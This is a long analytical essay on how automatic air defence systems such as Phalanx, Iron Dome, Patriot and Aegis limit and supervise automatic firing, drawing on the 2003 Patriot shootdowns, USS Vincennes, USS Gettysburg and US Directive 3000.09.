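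Even under the strictest order, a unit may normally fire at any missile that directly threatens it, whoever launched it, as the last column of the table shows. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado thought an anti-radiation missile was heading for their battery, so a stricter order would probably not have saved the aircraft.

### How Iron Dome predicts where a rocket will land

Iron Dome's geographic limit applies to where a rocket will land, not where it is in the air. The exact software is secret, but a calculation for an invented rocket shows the principle. It ignores air resistance and wind, which a real system has to include.

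1. **Estimate the trajectory.** Successive radar echoes put the rocket 2,000 metres up with its motor burnt out. It is climbing at 250 metres per second and moving forward at 300.
2. **Project the landing point.** The time left is t = (w + √(w² + 2gh)) / g, where w is the climbing speed, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity. This gives 58 seconds, in which the rocket moves forward 17.4 km.
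3. **Compare it with the protected areas.** The crew has marked a town as a circle with a radius of 2 km. Its centre lies on the rocket's path, 15 km ahead. The predicted landing point is 2.4 km from the centre, so it is 400 metres outside the circle.
4. **Ignore the rest.** The computer plans no interception for this rocket.

Errors in the radar's speed estimates could mean that the rocket hits the town despite the 400-metre margin. Suppose the estimate of each speed is typically wrong by 5 metres per second. An error of that size in the climbing speed moves the landing point by about 270 metres, and one in the forward speed moves it by about 290. If the two errors are independent, the typical combined error is about 400 metres, and the rocket has roughly one chance in six of hitting the town.

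A battery could wait for better data. After 10 more seconds, the same speed errors would shift the landing point by only about 330 metres, but the interceptor would have 10 seconds less to reach the rocket. The crew could instead add an 800-metre buffer around the town, which would bring this rocket inside the limit but nearly double the area to protect. If rockets fell evenly across the district, the battery would use about twice as many interceptors to defend the same town.

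### How many rockets Iron Dome leaves alone

Published figures suggest that Iron Dome does not fire at more than half of the rockets that cross into Israel. The National Interest's *Rocket Killer* gives Israeli military figures for a round of fighting in May 2019, and The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* does the same for August 2022. World Israel News breaks down a single barrage from 2023. The table omits 14 rockets from that barrage that fell short in Gaza.

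| Fighting | Rockets counted | Intercepted | Fell on open ground or in the sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 690 | 240 | 415 (60%) |
| August 2022 | 975 | 380 | 583 (60%) |
| One barrage, 2023 | 90 | 24 | 59 (66%) |

Counts for the two largest rounds of fighting before October 2023 are rougher. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, armed groups launched about 4,500 rockets and mortar shells in 2014, and the defenders identified around 800 as threatening. That would leave 82 percent as non-threatening, but the total includes projectiles that may have failed in flight. World Israel News says 3,400 crossed the border in May 2021, and All Israel News says at least 1,500 were aimed at populated areas, so at most 56 percent of those that crossed were not.

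The share is fairly stable across these rounds, which is some reason to believe it, but every count in the table comes from the Israeli military. A rocket may also have fallen on open ground because an interceptor missed it or no battery covered the area, rather than because the computer held fire.

Iron Dome's success rate is uncertain. The often-cited 90 percent, Janes explains, covers only rockets that the system judged to be heading for protected areas and fired at. An independent estimate in The National Interest's *Iron Dome* found that it stopped 59 to 75 percent of threatening rockets in 2014, against a claimed 92 percent. Part of the gap arises because the estimate includes towns that no battery defended. The estimate also counts every intercepted rocket as threatening, so it cannot detect interceptors wasted on rockets that would have landed in a field. Neither figure measures how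 often the system did not fire at a rocket that then hit a house.

Ignoring harmless rockets is usually justified as a way to save interceptors, but it also shortens the queue for approval. In one hour on 5 May 2019, Gaza militants fired 117 rockets towards the city of Ashdod. If the usual share of rockets needed an interceptor, about 47 of them did.

### Fewer objects, and only during an attack

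These limits reduce the number of aircraft that a system could hit by mistake. If planners had routed nine of every ten coalition flights in 2003 around the Patriot zones, the expected number of shootdowns would have fallen from 2 to 0.2, based on the observed rate of two in 41,000 flights.

Distance matters even more, because the area covered grows with the square of the range. A Phalanx gun that opens fire at 1.5 km covers about 7 square kilometres, one ten-thousandth of the area a 150 km interceptor can reach. If there is one aircraft for every 2,000 square kilometres, about 35 are within the interceptor's reach at any moment, while the chance that one is within the gun's reach is about 1 in 280.

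The defensive purpose also limits when a system may fire. Iron Dome has no targets until someone launches a rocket, and it stops firing when the rockets stop. LOCAAS, the American munition that searched for missile launchers on the ground, had no such limit and could have attacked a parked launcher that was threatening no one at the time.

Bode and Watts accept that crews operate air defences in controlled settings, but deny that this amounts to meaningful human control. The Tornado shooting partly supports them, because a zone limits how many aircraft are at risk but gives the operator no information about a particular track.

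### Zones that move and interceptors that reach far

Policy on these weapons often uses the term "local defence", but a warship's defended area moves with the ship, including into waters and airspace that other states use or claim. *Vincennes* was inside Iranian waters when it shot down Iran Air 655, as Admiral William Crowe, who was chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the shootdown, acknowledged in 1992. The airliner was on an established air route. Civil aircraft may keep using such routes in wartime until the responsible authority closes them, so a ship's movement can put airliners inside its defended area without any of them changing course.

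Long-range interceptors also broaden what counts as defence. American doctrine calls for air defence to begin as far from friendly forces as feasible, and to destroy enemy aircraft before they release their weapons. If an aircraft carries anti-ship missiles with a range of 100 km, a ship has to hit it more than 100 km away to stop it before launch. The target is then a crewed aircraft that has not yet fired, so the decision to shoot depends on a judgement about what the pilot is going to do. Iron Dome interceptors, by contrast, are fired at rockets that have already been launched.

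An interceptor with that reach can also cross a border. American commanders need specific authority to send forces across one, and the requirement can apply to surface-to-air missiles. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would go further by placing interceptors in orbit.

### Debris outside the protected area

A successful interception can harm people whom the rocket would have missed. Suppose a Tamir interceptor hits the invented rocket at 3,000 metres on its way down, 11 seconds before impact and 3.4 km short of the impact point. Fragments that keep their forward speed land near that point, while fragments that lose it fall almost straight down, up to 3.4 km short. If the rocket was heading for the near edge of a town, some of the wreckage falls on anyone living in front of the town. Fragments usually do less damage than an intact warhead, so the interception may still be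 worthwhile, but the map of protected areas does not show who is still at risk.

Ballistic missiles leave larger pieces. *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona* (All Israel News, 2026) quotes an Israeli security official who described the whole country as "full of shrapnel impact scenes" and said hardly anyone was counting the damage. This is one unnamed person's impression, and the official was arguing for Arrow 3, which intercepts missiles outside the atmosphere. But the remark suggests that published interception rates leave out real damage from shrapnel.

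### Too many batteries in 2003

Each extra battery protects more ground but also puts another radar and set of launchers under the routes of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted up to 40 American Patriot units in the 2003 war and 22 from four allied countries. The U.S. Army gives 41 American and 13 allied units, spread over eight countries. There were nine missile engagements, or one for every six or seven batteries.

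In its published summary, the Board said that with so many Patriot units and so many flights, even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown. MIT Technology Review reported the criticism more broadly, as a finding that Patriot was "overdeployed" because intelligence had overrated Iraq's forces. The summary does not use that word or blame the intelligence.

Crowding also increases interference between radars. If every battery in an area can disturb every other, going from four batteries to eight raises the number of pairs that can interfere from 6 to 28. John Pike, the director of the think tank GlobalSecurity.org, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned for so many Patriot batteries working so close together. Crowding is more relevant to the F/A-18 shootdown than to the Tornado shootdown, because a single battery misidentified the Tornado.

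Fewer batteries would also have weakened the defence. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its designated areas, and none of them caused damage or deaths. Commanders feared chemical warheads, so they wanted large defended areas and interceptions at high altitude, and they could not know how few missiles Iraq would fire. They could have kept the batteries and let fewer of them fire automatically at any one time. Fewer launchers could then have fired automatically at a false track, although the radars would still have interfered with each other.

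### Whether the weapon, the order or the situation is "defensive"

People who call these systems defensive may mean that the weapon can only be used for defence, that its orders allow only defence, or that each shot responds to an attack already under way. Which of the four systems count as defensive depends on the meaning used.

| System | The weapon | The order | The situation |
|---|---|---|---|
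| Phalanx | Mostly defensive, though a newer version also fires at small boats | Protect the ship | An object is closing fast on the ship |
| Iron Dome | Defensive | Protect the marked areas | A rocket is in the air and likely to land in one of them |
| Patriot | Can also attack aircraft at long range | In 2003, stop ballistic missiles and defend the battery | Clear for ballistic missiles, less so for aircraft |
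| Aegis | Some of its missiles can also hit ships | Depends on the mission and the captain's rules | Depends on the conditions in each rule |

The view that the weapon itself is limited to defence fits Iron Dome and largely fits Phalanx, because their short range leaves few other uses. It does not fit Aegis, and many Aegis ships also carry Tomahawk land-attack cruise missiles in the same launch cells.

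Orders can restrict a versatile weapon, but an order to defend does not by itself limit where the weapon is used or in what kind of war. The U.S. Army (2020) defines air and missile defence as defensive action against threats to "friendly forces and assets". Those forces may be invading another country, as they were in 2003, when some Patriot units moved into Iraq with the advancing troops. The Arms Control Association quotes an official post-war report which argued that Patriot should be more mobile because American forces were "now an offensive force". Similarly, in December 2024 *Gettysburg* was protecting an aircraft carrier hours after the carrier's group had struck Yemen. The U.S. Air Force also extends self-defence to a "threat of attack", so even a strictly defensive order can permit firing first.

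The situation is the most useful of the three tests for automatic firing, because a computer can apply part of it. It can check whether an object is closing on the ship or will land in a town, though not who started the war. A Patriot battery that stops a missile aimed at invading troops passes this test even though it is part of an offensive campaign. Patriot and Aegis pass it less clearly when they fire at an aircraft that has not yet attacked. The invented Aegis rule has no condition on where the track is heading, so it does not apply this test.

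The test also depends on the track being correct. On the night Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the computer showed a ballistic missile that was predicted to hit one of the batteries. By every measure available to the system, an attack was under way and the shot was defensive.

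## Who switches automatic firing on, and who can stop it

An air defence system uses its own track of an object to check every limit on target, place and purpose, so a false track can satisfy them all. Only a person can then prevent the shot, and only by noticing something the computer has missed.

People control automatic firing in three ways. They set the rules, activate the mode that lets a weapon fire under those rules, and can veto a shot. Different people often do these things, sometimes years apart, and each act requires time, information and skill.

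| Act | Who usually does it | Time | Information | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the rules | Engineers, planners, a ship's captain | Hours to years | What the enemy owns, but nothing about the objects that will actually appear | Foreseeing what else could match the rule |
| Activating the mode | Officers on watch or at a headquarters | Usually minutes or more | The day's threat and the friendly flights nearby | Knowing what the system will do once the mode is on |
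| Vetoing a shot | The crew at the consoles | Seconds, sometimes a minute or more | One track, mostly as the computer presents it | Spotting an error and contradicting the computer |

### Setting the rules and activating the mode

The people who set the rules have the most time, but they cannot know which aircraft will later match those rules. The engineers who set Patriot's broad criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles could not have known that a Tornado with a faulty transponder would meet them.

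Rules can also determine what a supervisor sees. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes an Aegis "Drop-Track" doctrine. It removes a track from the operator's display if the track meets preset criteria for a false one, such as an echo from bad weather. A less cluttered screen makes supervision easier. But if the criteria are too broad, the doctrine could also remove a real missile, leaving the operator unable to see it or overrule decisions about it.

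Officers who activate the mode know much more about the actual situation, such as whether friendly aircraft are returning and whether the enemy is firing one missile or thirty. With Patriot, the Army gave up part of this advantage. It first instructed crews to avoid automatic mode. By 2002, according to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that crews have very little time once the system has classified a track as a ballistic missile.

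Making automatic mode the default changes who decides to use it. A crew no longer has to judge that the situation calls for automatic fire, because the mode stays on unless someone judges that it should be switched off. The officers who wrote the 2002 guidance had in effect activated the mode for batteries whose circumstances they could not foresee. A year later those batteries faced nine missiles and some 41,000 friendly flights.

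Activation also goes wrong when the person giving the order does not know or forgets the system's current setting, as the tactical director did in the F/A-18 shootdown.

### How the job of watching changes the operator

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could be alert at the right moment. According to Hawley, Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiries into the 2003 shootdowns, interviewing experienced people at Fort Bliss and watching crews train. Hawley summarised the results for the Army in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.

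The main finding was that automation had turned Patriot's operators into monitors, but the Army had trained them for the old job. Operators of earlier missile systems made most of the decisions themselves, so they had to know what was happening. A Patriot operator in automatic mode has less to do but more indicators to watch. Nothing unusual happens for most of a shift, and people are poor at staying alert for rare events. When something odd appears, the operator has to work out what the system has been doing before judging whether it is wrong. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to catch up.

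The operators' skills also suffer. On a manual system, soldiers can learn on simple engagements and move on to harder ones. An automated system handles the simple engagements itself, and its designers expect the operator to handle those it cannot, so operators face the hardest engagements with little practice.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who says that software that filters information can hide the details an experienced operator would use to decide. It also keeps those details from beginners, who never learn to recognise the patterns. Over time, operators get used to receiving answers and stop looking for them.

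Simulators can make up for some of the lost practice, but trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody knows about. If they repeat the same fault in every course, crews learn to expect and handle it, but may be no better at recognising a new one.

Hawley and colleagues cite research which found that the more reliable the automation, the more harm it does when it fails, because operators stop checking a system that has worked well for a long time. In other experiments, operators did worse with automation that was less than about 75 percent reliable than with no automation at all. Ideally, operators would trust the system in some situations and doubt it in others. For example, a Patriot crew could learn to question a ballistic missile track when many other Patriot radars are operating nearby. The researchers were unsure whether even well-prepared operators could do this in combat.

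### Training that rewarded trust

The Army made these problems worse by teaching crews not to doubt the system. Hawley reports that after the 1991 war, Patriot's culture emphasised "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the training courses did not include this warning. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the courses for "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

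Hawley writes that the Army also shortened training and used less experienced crews after 1991, in the common but mistaken belief that a more automated system needs less expertise. The table compares how long people took to qualify for similar jobs in about 2005, as estimated by Hawley and colleagues.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant (an enlisted soldier) | About 9 months |
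| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28–40 months |

The researchers cite an estimate that becoming an entry-level expert in a complex activity takes 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work. At that rate, eight months comes to about 1,670 hours, a third of the total. The enlisted assistants probably got even fewer hours, because more than half of their 19-week course dealt with maintenance.

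Israel's 31-month route includes service in lower posts, so not all of it is instruction. The comparison does not establish that Israeli crews made fewer mistakes, and the researchers did not claim that Israel or the air traffic service had found the right length of training. Israel did, however, automatically remove officers from alert duty if they failed a periodic practical examination, whereas the American inquiry found that crews could qualify by completing drills.

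A person with a veto can press the button, or leave it alone, without exercising any control. Hawley and colleagues define "positive human control" as a decision to shoot or not to shoot that rests on conscious problem solving. An operator who simply follows the computer's recommendation does not meet this definition, even in semi-automatic mode. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Tornado shootdown fits his argument, since a person approved the launch based on the computer's label.

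It is less clear how much time the crew in the Tornado incident had to make a better decision. The British inquiry put it at about a minute, while Hawley puts it at less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time from the first warning and the time from when the crew had to commit itself. If Hawley's figure is right, better training could have helped only by teaching the crew to recognise the problem almost at once.

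Hawley's evidence is limited because his team studied two accidents after the fact and did not compare them with crews who had faced similar tracks and held fire. He had also warned the Army about automatic mode for years, so he had a stake in the conclusion. But his case is stronger than an explanation formed only after the accidents, because he wrote the warning down in 1992. Hawley says a member of the 2003 investigating team later told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened.

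He also warns against the opposite error. When many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who distrust the system and insist on checking every step could let some through. He supports a high level of automation for such attacks but objects to using it in situations that don't suit its logic.

### What the Army changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board recommended that Patriot move away from a "fully automated philosophy" and towards one that gives operators awareness and control of each engagement. It also wanted simulators that could present crews with confusing situations and surprises they had not been briefed on. Both recommendations address operators' ability to veto an engagement, the first by giving them more information and the second by building their skill.

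The immediate restrictions, described earlier, affected the other two acts. Putting launchers on standby made activation a separate step, and the Air Force's ban on firing without its authorisation changed the rules. The ban had to cover self-defence to be effective, because the Tornado shot had been permitted as self-defence against what the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Patriot did not fire again in that war. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

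In the longer term, the Army added oversight to the launch sequence, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training courses, and taught soldiers how to query the system about its classifications. It also tested a new control centre in the battalion's command post, similar to the room from which an Aegis cruiser's crew fights. Hawley quotes the judgement behind this change, that having two people conduct engagements from a van was "no longer viable".

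A test of new Patriot software in about 2006 raised doubts that these changes were enough. The crews completed their training events but did not reach the required standard, and friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still far too frequent. The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the training standard provided, but the request to release it to units mostly left out this problem. Crews may shoot more freely when they know they are in a test, so the result does not show how often such errors would happen in combat. It still suggests that exposure to past accidents had not taught crews to handle new ones.

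Hawley wrote in *Controlling armed robots* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from fully automatic use of Patriot. He predicted that with other armed robots, leaders would react to an accident with shock and then impose rules so strict that the weapon became useless. By 2017 he thought training was still too short and that soldiers moved on to other posts before becoming truly proficient.

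### More people in the decision on Aegis ships

The Navy's approach gives people a larger role. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems because their capabilities are similar, and the comparison helps clarify Druggan's ambiguous description of the Aegis modes. In the mode that Kahn and colleagues call "Auto SM", after the Standard Missile, the system finds threatening targets and notifies the crew, who must then engage them manually. Only Auto-Special fires without approval. Druggan thought "Auto" could sometimes launch without approval too, so the names may have changed between versions.

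| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Automatic engagement, by default, in 2002 guidance | Decisions by people |
| People involved | A small crew in a van, linked to a headquarters | Several qualified officers and sailors in one control room |
| What training taught about errors | Trust the system | Equipment can fail, including IFF |

Even when an Aegis ship is in an automatic mode, its sailors can identify tracks for themselves. A 1991 Navy training manual tells them that their IFF equipment may be faulty and that they should get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not answer.

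But a manual can prefer human decisions without preferring caution. The same manual tells sailors who are short of time and have no correct IFF reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following this instruction can shoot down a friendly jet with a broken transponder, as Patriot shot down the Tornado. The extra people help only if one of them has information that changes the decision.

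The two services also differ in ways that make them hard to compare. A cruiser has room for a large team and a captain on board, while a Patriot crew works in a truck and takes orders by radio. In the 2003 war, many friendly aircraft flew close to dozens of Patriot batteries. Patriot's two shootdowns in that war therefore do not establish that the Army's preference for automation caused more accidents than the Navy's approach would have. Two accidents on Aegis ships are better evidence on the narrower question of whether a human decision prevents mistakes.

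### USS *Vincennes* and the data that nobody used

The crew of *Vincennes* had more than seven minutes between detecting Iran Air 655 and hitting it, and Captain Rogers held his fire for part of that time. He and his officers still mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter on its way to attack. The crew's beliefs differed from the system's data on the most important point.

| Question | What the system recorded | What the crew believed |
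|---|---|---|
| Was the aircraft climbing or descending? | Climbing, like an airliner after take-off | Descending towards the ship |
| Whose data were they reading? | Possibly a different aircraft's, after the computer changed the track number | The airliner's |
| What was it? | Accurate data, but accounts differ on whether the system itself identified an airliner | An Iranian F-14 |

On the last row, Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* reports only that the official investigation found the ship's data accurate. The weaker claim is safer, because a display showing an aircraft climbing gives the crew a strong clue but does not identify it as an airliner.

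Accurate data did not help because the display made them hard to use. It did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so an operator had to read the altitude, wait, read it again and subtract, in their head or on paper. An operator who reads 3,000 metres and, 20 seconds later, 3,200 metres will calculate that the aircraft is climbing at 10 metres per second. But if the second reading comes from a different aircraft, one at 300 metres and landing on a carrier, the operator will calculate a steep dive of 135 metres per second.

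This could have happened on *Vincennes*. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway's 1992 thesis, which Ding uses, supplied the evidence for the theory that the computer changed the airliner's track number and the crew then read a landing aircraft's altitude. A simpler possibility is that operators read the airliner's distance as its altitude. The distance was falling as the airliner approached, so the mistake would have looked like a descent. Either way, a warning that the track number had changed, or an arrow marked "climbing", might have corrected the crew.

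Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in the Vietnam War, had argued for displaying changes in altitude. His managers had reasons to refuse, since space on the screen was limited, more numbers could overload the crew, and the radar's beam was too wide vertically to measure small changes well. Ding thinks the deeper problem was that the developers fixed the requirements early and heard too little from people who would use the system in combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

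Government auditors were investigating Aegis's testing before the shootdown. They found that crews could guess the direction and timing of a test attack, partly because other aircraft left the area shortly beforehand. Such tests gave little idea of what a crew would do with an ambiguous aircraft.

Investigators also looked at the crew's state of mind. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* a year earlier, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Congress and the Navy attributed the error to "scenario fulfillment", the tendency to ignore evidence that does not fit an expected story. Later researchers, including Dotterway, thought too much information on badly designed displays explained it better. Both causes can contribute, since a tired operator who struggles to read a number may settle on what the team already expects.

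Several people took part in the launch, but they all relied on the same report that the aircraft was descending. The sailor supervising the missiles asked for the order aloud, which confirmed only that the order existed. Adding another person to approve the shot would have achieved little unless that person had checked the altitude independently.

An automatic rule might have done better than the crew here. Under the invented Aegis rule described earlier, the system would not have fired, because a climbing airliner would have been far above the 100-metre limit. A broader rule covering attacking aircraft at any height could have included it. The case therefore supports automatic fire within narrow limits, but gives no reason to trust a computer with the whole range of targets the crew was considering.

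By Ding's count, the 153-page official report refers to Captain Rogers more than 70 times and never to RCA. The captain was responsible for the order. But an inquiry that focuses on the last person to act tends to recommend better personnel and can miss the rules and displays that others decided on years earlier.

### USS *Gettysburg* and a mistake made twice

The Navy spent more than ten years after 1988 researching crew training. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that Aegis operators needed practice in adapting to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train teams as well as individuals. Yet in December 2024 *Gettysburg*'s crew mistook a friendly F/A-18 for a cruise missile and shot it down, and narrowly missed a second friendly F/A-18.

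The Navy's investigation found that a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment contributed to the error, Air Force Times reports. These problems began well before the night of the shooting, and they affect a crew's ability to veto a launch more than its ability to fire. A crew can launch with a track and an order, but to recognise a jet as friendly it needs an IFF reply or a data link through which other ships and aircraft share information. If such equipment fails, a returning fighter and an enemy missile can both appear as unidentified objects closing on the carrier, and the person in charge has no way to tell them apart.

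The newspaper's headline describes "five minutes of chaos", which is 15 times as long as the longest ballistic missile engagement that Robertson described on *Carney*. If the crew had all five minutes to decide, someone had time to call a halt, but the five minutes may instead have covered several events that each allowed only a few seconds. The shot at the second jet is more informative than the duration. The crew did not correct its mistake after the first shot in time to prevent the second, so one wrong belief put two aircraft in danger.

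*Gettysburg* is a harder case for the Navy's approach than *Vincennes*. In 1988 the correct data were on the ship, and a better display might have brought them to the captain's attention. In 2024 the crew was working with failed equipment, and no display can show data that the ship does not receive. A crew in that position could still protect its own aircraft by not firing on tracks that approach along a return route, or by asking the carrier which jets were landing. Both require training with the rest of the carrier group.

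### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot them down, according to JNS's *Kuwait shot US pilots down in 'apparent friendly fire,' American military says*. Many readers would take "air defenses" to mean a ground battery, and one that fired at three friendly jets in quick succession would sound like an automatic system out of control.

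Reports soon pointed to a pilot instead. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which a US official blamed the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. According to Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, this account had replaced a ground-based system as the main explanation, but officials had not publicly confirmed it. In September 2026 the Congressional Research Service's figures listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire, Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. That category would cover both a fighter pilot and a missile battery, so the listing confirms which side fired but not how.

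If the pilot was responsible, a human decided to release each missile. A former US Air Force fighter pilot called the incident "perplexing" because a pilot on air defence duty should first query an aircraft's transponder. He added that even a silent transponder would not justify firing at jets that showed no hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, and a drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before. As on *Vincennes*, people who had good reason to expect an attack misread what they saw.

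The case is useful mainly as a warning about relying on early reports. Someone counting accidents in the first days of March 2026 could have attributed the loss of three aircraft to "air defence systems", and then to automation. The first public description of a shootdown often leaves out who or what decided to fire, and the correction gets less attention.

### The missing count of correct decisions

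These accidents show that having a human decide does not guarantee a correct decision. They can't show how often people make things better or worse, because there are only a handful of them, spread over 38 years and several very different systems. They are also known because something went wrong, whereas an operator's decision not to fire at a false missile track usually leaves no wreckage and leads to no inquiry.

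A fair test of the veto must measure both the share of the computer's mistakes that people catch and how often people turn a correct reading into a wrongful shot, as the crew of *Vincennes* did. Suppose a system sees 10,000 friendly flights and would fire wrongly at 10 of them if left alone. A crew that catches nine of those mistakes but makes three of its own reduces the total to four. A frightened crew that catches the same nine but makes 12 of its own raises the total to 13. Both systems had a human in the loop, and in both cases the record would contain only the shootdowns.

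Riggs's reporting allows a rough estimate of the first rate, the share of errors that people caught, for the 2003 war. Patriot crews fired on two friendly aircraft. Riggs also describes three occasions on which soldiers held back, involving the battery to the south that examined the flight data for White's wingman, the crews in Kuwait who nearly fired on a Navy jet, and Echo Battery, which had 15 missile symbols on its screen. Counting each decision once, people caught three errors out of five, or 60 percent. Counting each of Echo's 15 tracks separately, they caught 17 out of 19, or 89 percent. Neither figure is reliable, because there is no record of occasions Riggs did not hear about, and his sources only believed that Echo's tracks were friendly aircraft. Still, the estimates show that the same two shootdowns could have occurred with either a mediocre or a good human check.

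The accident record is more useful for explaining why a veto fails. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond the computer's label. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case misunderstood the setting he was working with. The *Vincennes* crew's display had the right number but made it hard to read, and *Gettysburg*'s crew was poorly trained and had broken equipment. Lack of time alone does not explain any of these failures, although it would be a large part of the Tornado case if Hawley's figure of ten seconds is right.

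Armed forces could measure both rates in exercises, where the evaluators know what every object is. The exercises would need to include false tracks, real missiles and friendly aircraft with failed transponders, in realistic proportions. Evaluators would need to run the same raid with the crew deciding and with the system firing by itself. Crews would also have to not know in advance which kind of raid was coming, a condition the Aegis trials of the 1980s did not meet.

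## How governments wrote these limits into rules

On 21 November 2012, some three decades after the Navy accepted Phalanx, the US Department of Defense put the limits on automatic air defence into a written policy, Directive 3000.09. The directive required three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it entered service. It exempted supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against fast or massed attacks. The January 2023 version keeps these rules but widens the exemption in places.

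An exempt weapon skips only the senior review and still needs testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that lets people apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. That standard requires a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. A captain who activates an Aegis doctrine statement hours before a missile appears would meet this standard.

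A weapon outside the exemption can still be legal. The three officials must review any supervised weapon that selects people as targets, and they may approve it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

### The exemption phrase by phrase

Each phrase of the 2012 exemption matches a limit that at least one of the four systems already had. The directive does not govern Israel's use of Iron Dome, but that system also fits much of the wording.

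| Phrase in the 2012 text | Limit already in use |
|---|---|
| "Human-supervised" | Phalanx's hold-fire control, the Aegis firing switch, Patriot's abort command |
| "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | Target classes made up of missiles, rockets and shells |
| "local defense" | Phalanx's short range, Iron Dome's marked areas, range limits in Aegis rules |
| "time-critical or saturation attacks" | Sea-skimming missiles that leave seconds, and raids too large to approve shot by shot |
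| "Static defense of manned installations" | Patriot and Centurion C-RAM guarding bases |
| "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | Phalanx and Aegis on warships |

The 2023 glossary defines a supervised weapon as one designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second. At that rate, if an operator needs two seconds to see that the gun is firing at the wrong target and stop it, it will have fired 150 rounds. Supervision of Phalanx therefore has to happen mostly before the gun opens fire.

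The exemption does not cover the selection of people as targets. Automatic fire is usually justified on the grounds that missiles have nobody on board, but the written rule is looser than that. A computer that targets a bomber selects an aircraft, even though the shot will probably kill the crew, so the natural reading of the exemption allows automatic fire at crewed aircraft.

The 2023 glossary does not define "local defence", and neither version gives a distance. Phalanx fits any reasonable meaning of "local". An Aegis rule that allows automatic fire within 25 km of the ship probably does too, but the case is much weaker for a rule that allows it out to 150 km, the full range of some interceptors.

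The directive's exemption covers weapons that "intercept attempted" time-critical or saturation attacks, so an attack must be under way. This excludes LOCAAS, which could have searched for and struck a parked launcher. But the directive does not say how little time makes an attack time-critical. Patriot's nine missile engagements in 2003 were not a response to a saturation attack, so its automatic mode would have fitted the exemption only if each missile counted as a time-critical attack. That is doubtful for a single ballistic missile.

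The exemption covers only manned installations and platforms, where people could die if the defence failed. This wording fits Phalanx better than Aegis. An Aegis ship that shoots down a missile aimed at a carrier 5 km away is defending another ship, which is hard to call onboard defence.

### What the 2023 version widened and narrowed

The Department of Defense reissued the directive on 25 January 2023. The main differences that bear on air defence are these:

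| Subject | 2012 | 2023 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets of exempt defences | Anything except people | Materiel (military equipment and supplies) | Slightly narrower |
| Bases | Static defence | Static defence, including by a networked weapon located elsewhere | Wider |
| Crewed ships and vehicles | Onboard defence | Onboard or networked defence | Wider |
| Uncrewed vehicles and vessels | Not covered | Exempt if deployed on operations | Wider |
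| Uncrewed platform that loses communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on board must not select new targets | No equivalent rule | Looser |
| Bounds on each engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints | Tighter |
| Paperwork for an exemption | None specified | Officials should document why a weapon is exempt | Tighter |

The change to "materiel" excludes little that the older wording allowed, since in ordinary military usage an aircraft or ship is materiel even with people on board. It mainly requires a weapon's designers to specify what the weapon may shoot at, instead of only what it may not.

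The networked-defence wording partly brought the rule into line with what Aegis had done since the 1980s. It also leaves open how far away the defending weapon may be. The sentence still includes "local defense", but an interceptor hundreds of kilometres from a base could arguably be part of that base's networked defence. Golden Dome's planned orbital interceptors would test that reading. The directive's flow chart, which helps officials decide whether a weapon needs senior review, omits the word "local".

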